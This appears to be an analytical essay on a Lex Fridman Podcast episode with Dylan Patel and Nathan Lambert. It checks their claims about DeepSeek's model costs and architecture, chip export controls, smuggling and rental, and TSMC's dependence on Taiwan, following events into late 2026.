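# Lex Fridman Podcast #459: Dylan Patel and Nathan Lambert on DeepSeek, AI chips and the US–China race

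## The episode and the dispute over DeepSeek's costs

*DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* is episode 459 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. It runs about five hours and came out at the start of February 2025. Fridman's guests were Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research company SemiAnalysis, and Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) who writes the AI blog Interconnects. They began with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and went on to the chips, data centers and export rules behind the rivalry between the United States and China.

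High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek released its V3 language model around December 26, 2024, and its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Its chat app then reached number one on the App Store, and shares of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell sharply. Nearly three hours into the conversation, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's transcript, Fridman announced that OpenAI had "just now" released a new model, o3-mini.

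Both guests had a stake in how people read these events. SemiAnalysis sells research to the finance industry, and Lambert told Fridman that he and Patel were "NVIDIA bulls", so they already believed that cheaper AI sells more chips. Lambert's institute is a nonprofit that publishes its own models with their data and code, and his team was trying to compare its work with R1 at the time. Their numbers are worth checking against other people's, though having a stake doesn't make them wrong.

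Training builds a model by adjusting its numbers, called weights, using data. Inference is running the finished model for users. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run them, but it kept its training data private. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning steps before it answers. These often run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token costs money to produce.

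The five-hour episode contains several kinds of claims, which need different tests. Patel's figure for DeepSeek's stock of chips is an estimate that was either true or false when he gave it, and evidence can settle which. His remark that the price of GPT-4-quality output, then about $2 per million tokens, would "probably" fall to cents is a forecast. Forecasts are judged as held, partly held, failed or undecided, based on the words used in the episode, including hedges, rather than what the speaker may have meant. Patel also said that chip controls make sense if very powerful AI arrives and are "really dumb" if economic growth stays at two or three percent. This claim is conditional, so it doesn't commit him to either view of the controls until one of the conditions comes true.

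### A breakthrough or a trend

Investors feared that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for very little money, and that American companies had therefore been overspending. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written in the weeks after the release, states the core of this view, that training took two months and cost about $5.6 million, one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) later recalled the fear about prices, that DeepSeek and China would turn AI models into a commodity.

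The guests thought DeepSeek's engineering was excellent and the panic misplaced. Patel showed Fridman a chart in which the price of output as good as GPT-3's fell from $60 or $70 per million tokens to about five cents, a 1,200-fold drop in roughly three years, or a little over tenfold a year. Patel said DeepSeek was the first to reach the latest point on that trend line, but was not below it. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) cited estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, and noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues the rate is closer to tenfold. S&P Global also called talk of a sudden shift in AI leadership misplaced, because Chinese labs had been speeding up for some time.

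The one-fiftieth figure can be roughly checked against the trend. Fifty times $5.6 million is $280 million, about what Patel estimated for GPT-4 ("a couple hundred million"), which OpenAI trained in 2022. Progress of four to ten times a year compounds to a factor of 16 to 100 over two years, so the headline ratio fits the trend if GPT-4 is the right comparison. But that range is so wide that a model would have to be more than 100 times cheaper to clearly beat the trend, and the guests' case would be stronger if the rate were known more precisely.

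### How V3 saves computation

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its layers has an attention part, which relates each token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In a "dense" model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, every token uses all 405 billion weights. DeepSeek instead used a mixture of experts, which divides the feed-forward work among 256 small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to eight of them, and one more expert handles every token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the number of weights active for each token at 37 billion out of 671 billion, about 5.5 percent.

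Other companies had used mixture of experts before DeepSeek. Patel credited OpenAI with the first such product, GPT-4, and the French company Mistral had published Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts. DeepSeek runs a much smaller share, one in 32 compared with Mixtral's one in four.

A known problem with using many small experts is that the router can come to favor a few of them during training, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves other chips idle. The usual fix adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek's engineers took most of the balancing out of the objective. The router computes a score *s* for each expert and picks the eight with the highest *s* + *b*, where *b* is a correction specific to each expert. After each training step, the software lowers *b* for overloaded experts and raises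 it for underloaded ones, always by the same fixed amount. The correction affects only which experts run, and the weight given to each one's output still depends on *s* alone. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty of the old kind to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Lambert would not say how much this change helped, only that such gains "add up over time".

The other big saving is in memory. While a model writes, it keeps a record of earlier text, the KV cache, made up of the "keys" and "values" that attention computes for each token. DeepSeek's latent attention, which it had introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, stores one much shorter vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it by matrix multiplication. A small extra key, stored alongside, carries the token's position. DeepSeek's own engineers, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*,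 compared the results with two dense models:

| Model | Training computation per token (billion operations) | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 | 70 KB |
| Qwen 72B (Alibaba) | 394 | 328 KB |
| Llama 405B (Meta) | 2,448 | 516 KB |

Memory matters most for reasoning models. If 64 users each have 10,000 tokens of working at once, the cache takes up about 45 gigabytes with V3's design and about 330 with Llama's. Lambert put the saving at 80 to 90 percent against the original transformer, and Patel added that rivals had already trimmed their caches by other means. Those rivals include Qwen and Llama, so the table shows a gain over designs already in use. The guests wrongly said that this memory grows with the square of the text's length. It grows in proportion to the length, because each token takes a fixed number of kilobytes, while the total work of attention grows with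 the square.

The saving in the computation column depends on which model V3 is compared with. V3 appears to need a tenth of the computation per token that Llama needed for training, but only 37 percent less than Qwen. The second figure is close to the "30% less compute" that Lambert offered as a rough figure for mixture of experts in general. V3 beat the other open models in DeepSeek's benchmark results, so the true saving is probably at least 37 percent. The exact saving depends on how large a dense model would have to be to match V3, and nobody trained one to find out.

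Splitting the model this way adds network traffic, because the experts sit on different chips and every layer has to send tokens across the network and back. DeepSeek's engineers found that V3 would spend about as long communicating as computing. Their hardware made this worse, because the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to fit US export rules, computes as fast as the original but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The engineers therefore scheduled the traffic by hand so that one piece of work computes while another is in transit. They also limited each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's cores (Patel put the total at a bit over a hundred) for moving data. They wrote some of this code in PTX, a language close to the hardware, where most companies would use Nvidia's standard library. They did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half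 the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Patel thought the biggest American labs did comparable low-level work without publishing it, and that code this specific might break with the next change of design.

R1 started from the same base model as V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. They first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers in a set format, with no human examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it improved. For R1, they added worked examples and training on human preferences, mainly so that people could read the output.

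### What the training cost

The famous $5.576 million figure is DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million H800-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 2,664,000 hours for the main training on text, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The total comes to 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using, so the account is at least consistent with itself. In the paragraph that gives the cost, DeepSeek also says that it excludes earlier research and experiments, but the headlines left this out.

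In *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen objected that comparing this sum with the hundreds of millions that American firms need is unfair, because hundreds of experiments came before the final run. He is right about that, but he and Patel both slightly overstated the case by adding that the figure omits V3's post-training. DeepSeek's table includes it, at $10,000.

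Lambert said in the episode that, as a rule of thumb, a lab making a notable advance uses two to four times as much computation on experiments as on the final training run. By that rule, V3's experiments would have cost $11 million to $22 million, bringing the total with the final run to about $17 million to $28 million. These figures exclude salaries and hardware purchases. The rule also describes labs in general, so DeepSeek may have spent more or less.

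The best case for a real leap comes from comparing final training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sets V3's 2.788 million GPU hours against the 30.84 million used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite training on the superior H100. That is a factor of 11, close to the factor of ten in computation per token. If the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, sparsity explains nearly all of the gap, and the hand-written scheduling helped by keeping network delays from cancelling the saving. The comparison with Llama may make V3 look too good, though. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek treated as V3's peer, at tens of millions of dollars. By that comparison, V3's final run was several times cheaper, far short of fifty times.

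DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought the omission was deliberate, because a figure would have shown that the company had more GPUs than its public account suggested. DeepSeek released the figure when the paper was published in *Nature*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate: 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating examples and 41,000 for R1, all on 512 chips. This is in addition to the cost of training V3, and equals about 5 percent of it. It excludes trials with a smaller model on older A100 chips. If DeepSeek's accounting is honest, SemiAnalysis guessed wrong about what the company was withholding.

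### Why R1 was so cheap to use

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1. Patel first attributed the gap to OpenAI's profit. He said the company's gross margin on inference was more than 75 percent, which would put its cost at $15 or less per million output tokens. The $15 figure is uncertain because he gave no source for the margin and did not break it down by model.

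Patel then discussed outside companies such as Together AI and Fireworks, which had downloaded DeepSeek's weights and were selling access at five to seven times DeepSeek's price. For R1, that multiple gives about $11 to $15 per million tokens, though this too is approximate because the chart on screen showed prices for V3. So efficient hosts making a modest profit were charging about as much for R1 as OpenAI spent running o1.

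This is hard to reconcile with Patel's conclusion. After allowing a factor of about five for OpenAI's profits and another five for the hosts, he said "there is still a gap", which he credited to DeepSeek's skill, including its model architecture. But those two factors multiply to 25, which accounts for nearly all of the 27-fold gap. The hosts also ran the same weights, with the same experts and latent attention, so model design cannot explain how DeepSeek undercut them. The difference has to come from serving software, scale or thin margins.

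Patel thought DeepSeek's margins were probably thin. Asked in effect whether the company made money on its API, the paid service for developers, he answered "Unknown, I don't actually think so", and his own company's written analysis described DeepSeek as selling at cost to win market share. A month later, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours at the end of February. The Decoder reported 608 billion input tokens, 56.3 percent of them served from a cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists computing costs of $87,072, at $2 per H800-hour, and revenue of $562,027 if every token had sold at R1's price. DeepSeek itself called the margin "theoretical", according to the Bloomberg story in Financial Express' *DeepSeek Claims a 545% Profit Margin* (2025).

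The 545 percent figure is profit divided by cost. It equals a gross margin of 85 percent, which on paper is higher than the gross margin Patel gave for OpenAI. Even if the whole day's costs are assigned to output tokens, a million of them cost 52 cents to produce and sold for $2.19. Actual revenue was lower because the app and website were free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and night-time users got a discount. DeepSeek did not publish its actual revenue, but it needed only about 15 percent of the theoretical amount to cover its chips. Patel's estimate therefore looks wrong for paid R1 tokens, though it could still be right for the company as a whole, which also has to cover salaries and research. The figures are DeepSeek's own and cover a single day, and its engineers may have improved the system since January.

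If DeepSeek was not selling at cost, scale and software must explain most of its low prices. Scale plausibly explains a good deal. With one expert in 32 active, a service needs about a thousand tokens in progress at once to give each expert a batch of 32, the size Zhao and colleagues use in their calculations. Mixtral would need 128. A service with DeepSeek's traffic reaches a thousand easily, but a small host may not. Software also matters. Lambert said that, in his experience, most outside versions of R1 "barely work". In 2026, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's V4 also ran badly on AMD's chips at launch, and that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster by day 26 without changing the model.

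### Fifty thousand GPUs

Patel told Fridman that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer had "closer to 50,000 GPUs". The V3 report's figure of 2,048 is compatible with this because it counts only the GPUs used for one training run. The fund and the lab shared their chips across trading, research and serving, and High-Flyer had announced a cluster of 10,000 A100s in 2021. SemiAnalysis's written estimate covers 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with "orders for many more" of the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. Patel and his colleagues did not itemize the remaining 30,000 or so, which were presumably H20s, and it is unclear how many of those had arrived. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, but said they were confident of a minimum of $500 million.

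DeepSeek's own disclosures add up to far fewer chips. Its February serving costs imply about 1,800 H800s running around the clock. Adding the 2,048 used for V3 and the 512 used for R1 gives about 4,400, assuming no chip is counted twice. This is weak evidence against Patel, because a company has no duty to list its other clusters and has strong reasons not to list any chips that reached China illegally. The serving figure is harder to reconcile with his estimate. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, it was using under 4 percent of them to serve its users only weeks after it had stopped signups for lack of capacity. That is possible if the rest were busy with research and trading, but it is strange. SemiAnalysis derived the 50,000 figure from a proprietary model that outsiders cannot check, and it remains unconfirmed.

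The weaker claim, that DeepSeek did not operate on a tight budget, is well supported. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that "Money has never been the problem for us" and complained instead about chips.

DeepSeek has since stayed close behind the American leaders at a lower price. TechInsights (2026) described V4, released in April 2026, as performing in the class of OpenAI's GPT-5 "at a fraction of the cost" and running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. V4 came out about eight months after GPT-5, and V3 had come out about seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model its admirers often compared it with.

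## Whether chip export controls hold China back

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls, which have limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Some people took this as proof that the controls had failed, and others as a reason to tighten them.

### Four views of the controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China had those chips too, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take the lead in everything. If it did not, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time, and might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. Amodei said the aim was to prevent Chinese military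 dominance, and that China should still share the benefits to science and medicine. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese labs, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

Patel's support for the controls depended on how soon AI transforms society. If that happens within about five to ten years, he thought, limiting China's computing power is the only way to create a sizable American advantage. If it doesn't, he said, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". Lambert explained that China could win by building its own chip industry and eventually selling subsidized chips to everyone, while Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, lose the sales that would have paid for their next generation of chips.

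Lambert expected less from the controls than Amodei did. He thought China would always be able to find the 2,000 or so GPUs needed to train a model like V3. Finding 100,000 to run a Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT would be much harder, so the controls would mainly limit how much AI China could run. As an example of how much running a model can cost, he cited OpenAI's o3, which had needed $5 to $20 of computing to answer one puzzle on a reasoning test.

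Critics think the controls backfire. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had a commercial interest in selling to China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

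The critics are probably right that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips, but Huawei was making good ones before 2022. On the podcast, Patel said that Huawei's Ascend 910 was the first AI chip made with a seven-nanometer process, ahead of Nvidia's and Google's. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, which Patel called a "multi-year setback". This supports the case for controls, because the restriction slowed a strong competitor. Amodei also denied that a chip shortage explained DeepSeek's efficiency, because he estimated that it had a third to a half as many chips as the major American labs.

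### Where Patel's argument can fail

Patel argued that chips are the only thing the United States can withhold from China. China has at least as many engineers as the United States, and it builds power plants faster. Some of its factories already draw more electricity than the largest data center then planned in America.

But plentiful electricity also weakens the controls, because a country with power to spare can make up for poor chips by running more of them. In April 2025, Patel's company described Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's best system of the time. It computes nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's system and uses about four times the electricity. The controls therefore depend on China being unable to make enough chips, even mediocre ones.

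Patel also argued that running models matters more than training them. He noted that Meta had bought more than 400,000 GPUs and used only 16,000 to train Llama 3. The example is weak because, as he acknowledged, most of the other GPUs were used to recommend Instagram videos. His general point is stronger, since a trained model has no economic effect until people use it.

Patel and Amodei both thought China might apply powerful AI to its armed forces faster than the United States would. If so, China could gain a military advantage with far less computing power, which is a problem for the military case for export controls. Controls that kept China from having such AI at all would then be very valuable, but Patel and Lambert expected them only to reduce how much of it China has. Patel's two scenarios also leave out the possibility that AI transforms society in eight or ten years and China has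 caught up in chips by then.

### What the weakened chips can do

The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has slower links. The US government banned the H800 in October 2023 by limiting computing speed alone, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Nvidia's specifications for the three chips are:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
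|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

Patel told Fridman that the H20 had one third of the H100's computing speed on paper. The true figure is 15 percent, so training a model on H20s would take nearly seven times as many chips. That ratio doesn't apply to running a reasoning model, which is usually limited by memory rather than computing speed.

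Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model in Patel's chart, has 126 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values in the KV cache, and each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers. That comes to 126 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. A user with a 16,000-token conversation needs 8.3 GB of cache, and 64 such users need 528 GB.

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. The model's weights take up 405 GB at one byte each, which leaves 235 GB, enough for the caches of only 28 users. Eight H20s have 768 GB, enough for 43 users. To write the next token for everyone, the chips must read all the weights and every user's cache, which takes about 24 milliseconds on either server. The H20 server can therefore produce about 50 percent more text in the same time. The H100s would use about 7 percent of their computing power and the H20s about 70 percent,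 assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which both chips perform at twice their 16-bit speed. Real systems fall short of these ideal figures, but the computing power the H20 lacks is mostly power the H100 would leave idle in this job.

Long answers also cost more per token. Patel put the rent of eight H100s at $16 an hour. At that price, serving 64 people who are each 1,000 tokens into a chat would cost about $1.10 per million tokens, compared with about $3.80 for the 28 people at 16,000 tokens.

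At 32,000 tokens, each user's cache doubles and the H100 server has room for 14 users. If memory use grew quadratically with context length, as the guests said, the server would have room for only seven.

### The rules after the episode

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, capped AI chip sales and cloud rental for most countries, including allies such as Portugal and Singapore. Patel said it looked as though the Trump administration would keep the rule and "potentially even strengthen" it. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

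Patel correctly predicted that the US would restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. He said Nvidia had shipped a million H20s to China in 2024 and had just canceled orders for about two million more, which he took as a sign that the company expected a ban. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. But Nvidia then warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. It probably wouldn't have faced charges that large if it had canceled all its orders in January, so the evidence behind Patel's forecast may have been poor.

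The ban was short-lived. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised to license H20 sales to China, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds.

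The US government was eager to approve these sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to move faster. But in July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler had told Congress only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived. China was turning most of them away. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that the Chinese government preferred to build demand for domestic chips.

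Chinese officials relaxed this policy in August 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) added that most were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

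Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that is some 80,000 chips, with roughly half the combined raw computing speed of the million H20s sold in 2024. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. Five days later, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on November 19, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

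The H20 and H200 sales make the controls harder to judge because the Chinese government was also limiting imports of American chips for much of 2025 and 2026. A shortage in China during those months is therefore only partly the result of US policy. China's limits also weaken Huang's argument, since American companies could not have won back the whole market just by getting permission to sell.

### Smuggling and rental

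Patel estimated that companies smuggled 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs into China in 2024, mostly through Singapore and Malaysia. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later gave a median estimate of 140,000 for that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand that includes Patel's figure. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s, they added more raw computing speed than the million legal H20s, which equal about 150,000 H100s.

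Lambert doubted that smuggling could grow from $1 billion to $10 billion without becoming obvious, and Amodei made nearly the same argument. Patel agreed with Lambert, although his own estimate of the trade, 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs, comes close to $10 billion. He said that a server worth $240,000 in the United States sold for $300,000 in China. If each server holds eight GPUs, that many would have been worth $6 billion to $9 billion at American prices and $7.5 billion to $11 billion at Chinese prices. Either his estimate is too high or billions of dollars' worth of chips can be smuggled without becoming obvious.

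Prosecutors have brought much smaller cases. The US Justice Department announced one in December 2025 involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and Martin links to a report of a 2026 arrest over an alleged $300 million scheme. The two cases together involve about 15,000 chips. Investigators presumably find only part of the trade, so this doesn't refute Patel. A larger case may follow. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang's resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

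Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was simpler. Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more than 500,000 GPUs, mostly rented, and that it was Oracle's biggest GPU customer and probably Google's second biggest. He jokingly called ByteDance the largest "smuggler", but the rentals were legal, and ByteDance used the chips mainly to recommend videos. The diffusion rule would have restricted large rentals, but after its repeal Chinese companies could keep using chips overseas that they could not import.

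The administration moved to close this gap on November 16, 2026. Tang reported that the new rule requires overseas data centers serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

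Rental may have been far larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue in 2027, according to Technopolis News. That is about five or six times the yearly rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China just before they stopped. Some of the lost sales would have served customers who are not Chinese, so the forecast only roughly indicates Chinese demand. But if even half of it came from Chinese demand, the controls affected where Chinese companies used American chips more than whether they used them for most of the period since the episode.

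### The gap in computing power and in models

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. Its list covered only a fraction of the world's systems and grouped them by location, so computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad did not count toward China's share.

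Huawei could not fill the gap in 2025. In June, Kessler told Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, about a twentieth of the GPUs that Patel said Nvidia made in 2024. Amodei had also called Huawei's chips substantially less capable than Nvidia's. In August 2026, James described Chinese chips as cornering their home market, and DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei's hardware. But the Chinese government had kept out most competing chips, so market share is poor evidence of quality.

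Chinese labs report shortages of computing power. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Lin's remark complicates Lambert's view that the controls would limit use more than training, because serving customers and training draw on the same chips, and a company that puts paying customers first will cut back on research.

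The shortage has not clearly widened the gap between American and Chinese models. Amodei judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, and V4 was eight months behind GPT-5. Lambert's forecast has therefore partly held. Chinese companies kept training good models, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much less AI China can run. The steady lag doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese labs could rent American chips throughout this period and learn from the outputs of American models.

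The November 2026 rule allows a better test if the government enforces it. Suppose Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips and Huawei does not replace them. If the lag then grows well beyond eight months over the next two years, that would be strong evidence that computing power had been the limit, as Amodei believes. If the lag stays the same, the case for controls would have to rest on limiting how much AI China can run. To test that, researchers would need to know how many tokens Chinese companies serve from models of a given quality, and how many customers they turn away or slow down for lack of chips.

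## Taiwan, TSMC and the course of US–China competition

TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that the United States withholds from China, and makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. American chip policy therefore depends on a few factories within reach of the Chinese military.

### Why chipmaking gathered in one company

A factory, or fab, for the most advanced chips costs $30 billion to $40 billion or more, according to Patel, and the price rises with each generation. A company that sells $1 billion of chips a year would need more than thirty years of revenue to pay for one. Two or three decades ago, he said, 20 to 30 companies could make the most advanced chips, but most dropped out when they could no longer afford the next fab. AMD, which nearly went bankrupt, sold its fabs to an Abu Dhabi fund.

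Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 as a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. A foundry can fill one fab with orders from phone, car and AI companies, so the fab earns back its cost and helps pay for the next. Patel said Nvidia was the only chip company founded in the foundry era with more than $1 billion in revenue. That is wrong, since MediaTek and Marvell, both founded in the 1990s, also exceed that figure. The correction strengthens his case, because it means foundries gave rise to more big chip designers than he allowed.

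Running a fab takes expertise as well as money. Patel said making a chip takes tens of thousands of steps, and small failure rates compound. With 10,000 steps that each succeed 99.99 percent of the time, only 37 percent of chips would work. Raising the success rate to 99.999 percent per step would bring that to 90 percent. Some engineers spend their whole careers improving one of these steps, and outsiders can learn little of what they know from published papers.

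Patel also pointed to Taiwanese work habits. Top graduates of the island's best university join TSMC for $70,000 to $80,000 a year, and after an earthquake its engineers drive to the fab without waiting for a call. He still thought Americans were capable of this work, because Intel had led the industry for more than 20 years before it fell behind.

### What Arizona could do without Taiwan

TSMC can make chips in several countries, but Patel said it develops its new processes in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Only Intel, in Oregon, and Samsung, in South Korea, do comparable work. He therefore called TSMC's Arizona site "a paperweight" that would stop producing "within a year, couple years" if Hsinchu disappeared.

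The site is certainly useful while Hsinchu exists. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. It is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the first fab had begun to contribute to profits. The two articles give this timetable (the names of processes stand for generations of technology rather than measured sizes):

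| Arizona fab | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm class | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not stated | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not stated | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |

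TSMC began making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona's second fab will start nearly five years behind. This fits Patel's view that Arizona follows work done in Hsinchu.

His forecast of a shutdown is harder to support. A fab that has mastered a process can keep repeating it without new research. It would stop if it ran out of parts or materials, or had a fault that only Hsinchu's specialists could fix, but Patel didn't say which of these would happen within two years. Packaging may be the more immediate weakness. AI chips need advanced packaging to join processors to memory, and TSMC started early construction of its first such plant in Arizona only in 2026. Without Taiwan, Arizona might keep making the silicon but be unable to turn it into finished AI chips. TSMC also plans a research and development center in Arizona, which would weaken Patel's argument if its engineers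 develop new processes there.

### The price of self-sufficiency

Patel thought it would take "a decade and a trillion dollars" for the United States to make all its own chips. The CHIPS Act, the main American subsidy, provided about $50 billion over roughly six years. Patel said China spent something like $200 billion a year, but he gave no source.

TSMC's plans suggest that a trillion dollars is about right. The company raised its Arizona commitment from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion, then to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. (Trump said $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC told Reuters that the figure hadn't changed.) According to the City of Phoenix, the finished fabs would hold about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. If $265 billion buys 30 percent, all of that capacity would cost about $880 billion. This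 estimate is crude, because some of the money pays for older processes and the United States needn't make the chips that TSMC sells elsewhere. It also leaves out memory and the cheap chips in cars and refrigerators. Patel's estimate of a decade looks optimistic, since TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 and had one fab in production there more than six years later.

Trump was threatening tariffs on Taiwan when the episode came out, and Patel wondered whether they would persuade TSMC to build more in America. A trade deal of January 2026 capped the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and promised favorable treatment under any future chip tariff to companies that build in the United States. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. to Cut Tariffs on Imports from Taiwan* (2026), a company may import 2.5 times its planned American capacity without paying the chip tariff while it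 builds a fab, and 1.5 times its new American capacity once the fab is complete. A company that uses the full allowance after completion would still make only 40 percent of its American supply locally and import the other 60 percent.

The chip tariff was still only a threat in May, when Reuters published *Taiwan says US has no timetable for chip tariffs* (2026). The Trump administration proposed other new tariffs on 14 trading partners in November, and RYT9, a Thai news service, reported that Taiwan expected to keep its 15 percent rate.

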